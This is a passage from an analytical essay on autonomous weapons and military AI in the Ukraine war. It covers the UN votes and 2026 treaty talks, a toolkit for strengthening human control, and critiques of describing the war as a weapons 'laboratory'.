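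Russia's explanation of its votes on autonomous weapons is the best documented, and it concerns procedure. According to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023), Russia opposed the first resolution to protect the existing expert group in Geneva. In the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), its delegate said that the second resolution pursued "an unacceptable goal". Russia also voted against ten of the resolution's paragraphs individually. Russia is testing drones without operators, so it has an obvious interest in avoiding new rules, but its diplomats could object to the resolutions without mentioning that interest.

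The United States changed its vote from yes in 2024 to no in 2025, after a new administration had taken office. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* covers two further resolutions, one on military AI in general and one on AI in the command of nuclear weapons. That autumn, the United States also voted against resolutions on an arms race in outer space and on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East. A general change in attitude to UN disarmament work is therefore a likelier explanation for the changed vote than lessons from drone warfare in Ukraine.

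Other delegations may well have cited Ukraine in Geneva or New York. It would take a systematic reading of their speeches to establish how often they did so, and for which side of the argument. The votes alone are not enough to show this, especially since a yes vote commits a government to so little.

### The treaty talks of 2026

Guterres had called for a binding treaty by 2026. The last chance that year to start negotiating one within the weapons convention was its Seventh Review Conference, in Geneva in November. In September, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Treaty supporters thought the expert group had heavily weakened its report to reach this agreement.

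Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiations. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention has 128 parties, and its consensus rule lets any one of them block a proposal.

In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the draft changed through the last night. He writes the newsletter of Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and bases part of his account on what delegates said in the corridors. The proposal began as a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon it was a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. It became a protocol again, then an "instrument" with both binding and non-binding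 elements. At around two in the morning, the draft mandate was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

States therefore agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, without deciding whether it will be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" in Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but admitted that it could also be viewed pessimistically. Russia had voted against UN resolutions for three years on the grounds that the Geneva process needed protecting. When that process neared negotiations, the Russian delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any.

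The war in Ukraine did not necessarily cause the failure. Human Rights Watch reported in January 2024 that a handful of major military powers had repeatedly used the consensus rule to block a treaty since talks began in 2014. Most of that period came before the full-scale invasion. The war may have made Russia more stubborn, but Russia's conduct differs from its earlier conduct in degree at most.

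### Other reasons why norms may be changing

Ukraine is one of several places where governments and the public have seen AI used in war. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, attributes the call for a treaty to the growing use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars. When the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted in November 2024, Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) used Israel's AI tools in Gaza as its main example of harm. It criticised Russian and American weapons programmes but did not mention the war in Ukraine. Campaigners choose examples that will persuade people, so this is better evidence of the public argument than of what influences defence ministries. But a diplomat who has become more worried about AI since 2023 could easily have been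 thinking of Gaza rather than Ukraine.

The 2026 war with Iran came too late to affect the American vote of December 2025, though it may have hardened positions by the time of the Review Conference. Israel abstained in 2023 and 2024, then voted no in 2025. By then its own forces had used targeting software during two years of fighting in Gaza, so it did not need to draw on Ukraine's example.

Rivalry between the United States and China is harder to separate from the effect of the war. Each would have reason to build autonomous weapons in case the other does, even if Russia had never invaded Ukraine. Both can also study the war to learn which designs survive jamming. If either government then relaxes its rules on human control, its officials could cite Ukraine as proof that the technology works even if their real motive was fear of falling behind. Evidence for crediting the war would be that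 the government had considered and rejected looser rules before 2022, or that it adopted a specific practice first seen in Ukraine.

These causes can also work together. Governments may get designs and data from Ukraine, adopt them because of rivalry, and use them in a war elsewhere. "Living laboratory" would then fairly describe where the weapons came from, but it would do little to explain why governments accepted them.

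### Whether practice can also strengthen control

Many people think wars like this one make regulation unlikely. A country under attack will not give up a weapon its enemy is using, and in Geneva the enemy can veto any rule that would bind both. Meanwhile, armies are buying more AI weapons and getting used to them. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer told the Associated Press after the conference. Pope Leo XIV and many humanitarian groups want governments to act before these weapons become too common to regulate easily.

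The argument is strong when applied to a treaty that includes Russia, but weaker as a forecast about norms in general. Ninety-eight states backed binding rules in the fifth year of the full-scale war, and according to Deen, the fighting itself added to the demand. Activists also say that autonomous attacks have so far happened only in select instances, so there may still be time to act before they become routine.

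Bode and her colleagues have a different reply, which does not depend on the talks in Geneva. They argue that careful routines should be able to strengthen human control, since careless ones can weaken it. Their follow-up project, AutoPractices, aimed to collect such routines from people who develop, use or study military AI. Nadibaidze and Bode's *Map of Practices* grouped the answers from surveys and interviews into eight themes, which the team then developed into a toolkit, *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (AutoPractices Project, 2026). Forty-nine people took part, including lawyers, engineers, campaigners and serving or former soldiers.

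The project divides a system's life into nine stages, from before development begins until its users review or retire it. At the research stage, developers can design a screen that clearly shows when the software is not working as planned. Before signing a contract, buyers can identify a product's known limits and the conditions in which they expect to use it. Commanders can write limits on the system's tasks into targeting doctrine and rules of engagement. After use, a military can compare what the system did with what it was supposed to do, and withdraw it if they differ. The project also warns against reducing the human role in a decision to a veto or a nominal approval, because an army could do this and still truthfully say that it keeps a human in the loop.

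If Britain applied the toolkit's advice to set boundaries early to its plan for Avengers Labs, it would decide now what a drone may do after it loses contact. Once companies have trained and sold a drone that searches for new targets, the ministry would have to pay to remove a function that already works. Britain could set this limit without the consent of other governments in Geneva. Ukraine could do the same when it revises its ban, for example by specifying how much time and information a pilot must have before approving a target.

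No test results support the toolkit. It is based on what participants, chosen for their expertise, said would help, and it does not compare units that follow the advice with units that do not. Some of the advice would also be hard to follow at the front. Regular training and feedback between users and developers take time, though Ukrainian engineers already revise their software in response to what soldiers tell them. The harder problem is that more control can prevent a strike. If a jammer cuts the link to a drone attacking a truck and the rules require the drone to abort, the truck gets away, and a commander who is short of soldiers has to accept that.

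## Objections to calling the war a laboratory

Some critics of the term "laboratory" think the new weapons have performed too poorly to deserve so much attention. Others accept that armies and companies are experimenting in Ukraine, but think the word makes this sound more orderly or more innocent than it is.

### Whether the phrase exaggerates

Kunertova and Herzog (2024), in *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies Transform, but Do Not Lift, the Fog of War*, compared claims about drones, AI, open-source intelligence and hypersonic missiles with how these performed in Ukraine, and found large gaps. Their most telling AI example is the Lancet-3, a Russian loitering munition that was supposed to find and attack targets without human intervention. Russia apparently fielded it too early and had to issue a "product recall". Ukraine's AI-enabled drones were not fully autonomous either, they wrote,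 because they pointed out targets to human pilots, who then struck with FPV drones. They also thought talk of a drone revolution did harm by drawing attention away from the shortage of artillery shells.

Despite their scepticism, Kunertova and Herzog repeat a sales claim in the same paper. They state as fact that Palantir's software enabled most of Ukraine's military targeting, citing the TIME report in which Karp said so. They also credit technology firms with turning Ukraine into the world's research and development lab. They therefore accept that firms are testing new technology in the war, even though they dispute that it will decide the outcome. Such testing can be real even if the products disappoint.

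Their account of autonomy, written in early 2024, more than two years before the Zaporizhzhia attack, is now dated. By August 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, interceptor drones accounted for nearly 30 per cent of Ukraine's aerial kills, with success rates as high as 95 per cent when AI assisted them. The 95 per cent figure is a best case from an outlet that the Ukrainian government backs, but the trend is clear enough. The broader argument that no single technology wins a land war still looks sound after more than four years of fighting.

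The growth of autonomy does not answer an objection to the word "AI" itself. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) surveyed what the term "military AI" covers, from targeting software to programs for maintaining aircraft and searching the Pentagon's policy documents. (The lead author is the Nathan Wood who defends limits set in advance.) They argue that a criticism of one system often does not apply to another. Clearview, a facial recognition program that its makers offered to Ukraine, may match a face to the wrong person. Primer's software may misunderstand a harmless local expression. The main worry about terminal guidance is whether it reliably hits the right target.

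The interceptors illustrate their point. Software that steers one drone into another in mid-air raises few of the questions raised by a drone that searches a town for targets, yet both count as successes of the AI laboratory. Writers can meet this objection by naming the system they mean, but the general term is still useful. Bode told Ruigrok that she fears a "slippery slope" from reduced human control in war to reduced control in policing, welfare and employment, and it is hard to discuss that possibility without a word that covers all of these systems.

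### A war as an experiment

One way to measure how much terminal guidance helps is to give it to some crews at random and compare their results with those of crews without it. Nobody has published such a trial from Ukraine. Bondar's interviewees credited guidance with a large increase in success rates, but Kunertova and Herzog attribute an almost identical difference to the pilots. In their account, newly formed units under politically connected commanders commonly hit 10 to 15 per cent of the time, and special forces or intelligence units up to 70 or 80 per cent. If the best-trained units also get the best guidance modules, these figures cannot show how much of the difference is due to training and how much to guidance.

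The people at risk did not agree to take part. Sanders (2023), in *Why Ukraine should not become a testing ground*, warned that suppliers might have a secondary interest in trying out new technology in a real conflict. She argued that this could harm civilians, destroy more of Ukraine's infrastructure and cause unnecessary suffering to soldiers on both sides. Her main example of apparent field-testing was Russia's use of Iranian Shahed drones, which she doubted Russia had time to check properly before they reached the front.

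She had in mind the legal review required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances", according to the text published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Most states, including Ukraine and Russia, are parties to the treaty. The ICRC recommends that the review start as early as possible and says it must come before the weapon's first use. Reviewers can approve the weapon, stop it, require changes or restrict how soldiers may use it.

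The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* explains that, in the ICRC's view, a state must review an approved weapon again if a modification affects its use. Ukrainian drones can now recognise targets at longer range, which arguably calls for a new review, and many of the software updates that engineers make in response to jamming might call for one too.

Few governments seem ready to review weapons on this scale. ICRC's *Review of new weapons* notes that only a few countries are known to have formal review procedures. According to the law firm Asters, Ukraine's government has a special procedure for buying innovative products and putting them to "experimental combat use". The Ministry of Defence wants to get products to the front even faster. Ukraine had seven drone manufacturers when the full-scale invasion began and now has more than 500. None of this in itself breaks Article 36, because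 a state may try a new weapon in combat once it has passed review, but lawyers need to examine each product before a unit receives it.

Some states argue that only the country using a weapon has to review it. Sanders replied that expecting this of Ukraine while it fought for survival was unfair and unrealistic. She wanted donors to check that a weapon could be used lawfully and to train Ukrainian soldiers to use it that way, as Australia did. Her proposal suits tanks donated by a government better than prototypes supplied by a company, because Article 36 binds states. A private firm that sends a drone directly to a Ukrainian unit through Test in Ukraine may never face a review at home.

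Defenders of testing can rightly say that no peacetime range reproduces Russian jamming and that Ukraine cannot wait for a perfect trial, but these are reasons to review weapons quickly, not to skip reviews. The Lieber Institute's *Field-Modified Weapons under the Law of War* argues that reviews need not be burdensome as long as they are systematic and a senior authority conducts them. The war is a poor laboratory in the scientific sense, and figures from it deserve less trust than the word "laboratory" implies. Engineers can still learn there whether a drone survives a jammer. Sanders herself did not want military aid to stop.

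### Ukrainians as test subjects

In July 2026 the Order of Malta's embassy held a conference in Kyiv on AI in Ukraine's humanitarian crisis. *Order of Malta Calls for Human-Centered AI to Support Ukraine's Recovery* (Makarevych, 2026) reports a warning that AI there must not become a playground for unethical experiments. The speakers were discussing uses such as demining and health care, but the same worry applies to weapons. Calling the war a laboratory can also cast Ukrainians as passive subjects, because researchers make the decisions in a laboratory.

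Ukrainian ministers made many of the decisions themselves. Oleksii Reznikov, then defence minister, offered the country to Western arms makers as a "testing ground" in July 2022, according to a summary of CNN's reporting. Fedorov told TIME that "our big mission is to make Ukraine the world's tech R&D lab". It would be condescending to describe these men as victims of foreign experimenters. But a minister's invitation does not mean that conscripts or families living near the front consented, and people in Zaporizhzhia had no say in Russia's use of drones there.

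Officials and commentators in Moscow use the same vocabulary to shift responsibility for the war. In May 2026 Alexander Bortnikov, the head of Russia's security service, said that Ukraine had become "a testing range for new weapons, the training of military AI systems", and blamed false Western promises of EU membership, according to TASS's *West seeks to manipulate people, turns Ukraine into testing range*. In October, Sputnik's *Russian Military’s AI Integration Work Is Tit-for-Tat Response to NATO’s Experiments* (2026) presented Russia's new AI training hub for drones as a reply to NATO. The accusation has become a justification for Russia's own programme, but it leaves out the reason the war is taking place in Ukraine, which is that Russia invaded.

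The choice of word matters to propagandists. Detector Media's *Ukraine has become a laboratory for testing Western weapons* found that pro-Russian channels had doctored a CNN headline to replace "testbed" with "laboratory". The change was small, and CNN itself had quoted a source who called Ukraine a "weapons lab". The channels may have preferred "laboratory" because Russian officials have long accused the United States of running secret biological laboratories in the region. Thanh Vinh's (2026) *Experts analyze the role of NATO's military technology laboratories in Ukraine* reports that the Russian commentator Alexander Stepanov made the weapons-testing and biological laboratory accusations together in May 2026. Russian officials' misuse of the description does not make it false, but it is a good reason to specify who is testing what, and on whom.

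Many of Ukraine's defenders object to the whole discussion because they don't see why a country fighting for its existence should have to justify its tools to people who are safe. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that "when facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible". He expects this always to clash with international law to some extent. His claim is plausible as a prediction, but as a justification it would excuse any weapon, even though the laws of war bind a country defending itself as well as the one attacking it. The argument is also much stronger for a drone that Ukraine needs this month than for a foreign company's prototype, which may be more useful to the company than to Ukraine.

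### "Battle-tested" as a selling point

Companies benefit from the phrase whether or not their products work. Branka Marijan's *Ukraine's battle-tested tech* (The Ploughshares Monitor, 2024) describes how military technology becomes easier to sell once it has been proven in combat, especially software that began as a civilian product. Canada's privacy commissioner had found that Clearview broke the law by collecting people's pictures from social media, but Ukrainian officials used its software to identify the dead and Russian soldiers, which let the company present itself as a useful partner to security agencies.

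Ukraine had its own commercial reasons to call the war a laboratory. Marijan cites an estimate that only 58 of about 200 Ukrainian drone companies had government contracts, so the industry needed money from abroad. A reputation as the world's best place to test weapons helps attract it.

In *Private Tech Companies, the State, and the New Character of War* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues connect this marketing to how investors fund the firms. The value of venture capital deals in defence grew eighteenfold between 2014 and 2023. When a company's market value depends on its perceived success in a war, its interests may diverge from those of the country it is helping. They note that companies do not run the whole laboratory, because Ukraine has kept some control by developing Delta itself.

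Buyers also take combat experience seriously. In October 2025 Peter Boysen, the chief of the Danish army, said of new technologies, "I'm never going to buy anything that hasn't worked in Ukraine". His remark appears in the Libertarian Institute's *NATO States Say New Weapons Systems Must Be Tested in Ukraine* (2025), which is hostile to NATO, but his preference is sensible because a combat record is better evidence than a brochure. If many armies adopt his rule, however, every manufacturer will have a reason to get its product into a war.

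The commercial objection gives readers good reason to distrust performance claims, but it cannot show that the laboratory description is wrong, since a company may profit from saying something true. "Battle-tested" means only that someone has used a product in battle, as is the case with the Lancet-3. A buyer would also need to know how often the product failed, what it hit by mistake and whether operators could stop it.

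### Earlier laboratories and present choices

Outsiders had tried out weapons in other countries before Ukraine. Germany did so in the Spanish Civil War of 1936–39, which Hermann Göring called a chance "to test my young Luftwaffe" (Galeotti 2022, *Ukraine is becoming a showroom for modern weaponry*). Western armies were also planning to experiment in combat before Russia's full-scale invasion. Marijn Hoijtink, a political scientist at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, traced these plans in an article published less than three months after the invasion began.

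*‘Prototype warfare’* (Hoijtink, 2022) describes an "experimental way of warfare" in which armies send small numbers of unfinished systems to soldiers early, see what fails and try again. One British general expected deployed operations to become "the ultimate laboratories for innovation". Hoijtink's main concern is that armies can treat failure, as well as success, as a reason to continue, because they learn from it and conclude that they need a better experiment. Criticism that a system is ineffective therefore has little force, while other people, "over there", suffer the consequences of its failures.

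Her detailed case is a Dutch army data centre, not a battlefield. Set up in March 2020 to help with the pandemic, the centre tracked Dutch protest movements online without a legal basis. When a newspaper exposed this, the defence minister defended the centre as merely experimental. But the minister also suspended its work and ordered an investigation, so calling it experimental did not protect it completely.

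The theory fits foreign companies in Ukraine better than it fits Ukrainian units. A firm whose drone fails near Kharkiv gets a useful report without facing the danger to the crew that relied on it. Ukrainian soldiers bear the consequences of their own failures, which can make them more cautious, as happened when recognition software mistook one of their own for a Russian.

Calling the war a laboratory can also suggest that its results are bound to spread, as a scientific discovery does. Bode rejects this. She told Ruigrok that people too often present AI as something that simply happens to us, and that policymakers and designers "make choices about technologies" with deep consequences for norms. Jamming can leave a desperate army with fewer options, but governments still choose among them. Both armies face jamming, yet Ukraine officially requires a person to verify targets, while Russia has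 reportedly sent drones into a city to find their own targets. The critics are largely right about history and inevitability, though the scale of AI use in Ukraine is new.

### Whether the lessons transfer to other wars

A NATO army might fight quite differently from the armies in Ukraine. *Drone Warfare And Officer Training* accepts that the war is mostly a land war, without the air superiority and joint operations that NATO doctrine relies on. It argues that the lessons still matter because Russia is likely to use them in any later war. Russia has opened a military school for drone officers and introduced drone techniques in ordinary schools. NATO could therefore have to fight this kind of war even if its doctrine doesn't provide for one.

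Technical lessons about jamming should transfer to any war with jammers, but lessons about choosing targets depend more on whether civilians are present. Ukrainian drone units try to ensure that nothing survives within 5 km of their infantry and that no vehicle survives within 10–15 km. Few civilians remain in these areas, so almost any moving vehicle is likely to be military. Marijan warns that tools that are useful in Ukraine could kill many civilians if a state used them against irregular fighters in a crowded city.

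A hypothetical example shows how large the difference could be. Suppose that recognition software flags 95 per cent of military vehicles as targets and wrongly flags 2 per cent of civilian ones. On a stretch of front with 95 military vehicles and 5 civilian ones, it will flag about 90 military vehicles and usually no civilian ones. In a town with 10 military vehicles and 990 civilian ones, it will flag nine or ten military vehicles and about 20 civilian ones. About two-thirds of the vehicles it flags in the town are civilian, although its error rates are the same in both places.

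Real software would probably do worse in the town, because its developers trained it on pictures from the front. Fighters there may also drive ordinary cars that look the same on camera as their neighbours' cars. An army that buys a drone with an excellent record in Ukraine would therefore have to test it again for wherever the army plans to fight. Article 36 already points in this direction, since it requires reviewers to ask whether the law would forbid a weapon in some circumstances, even if it allows the weapon in others.
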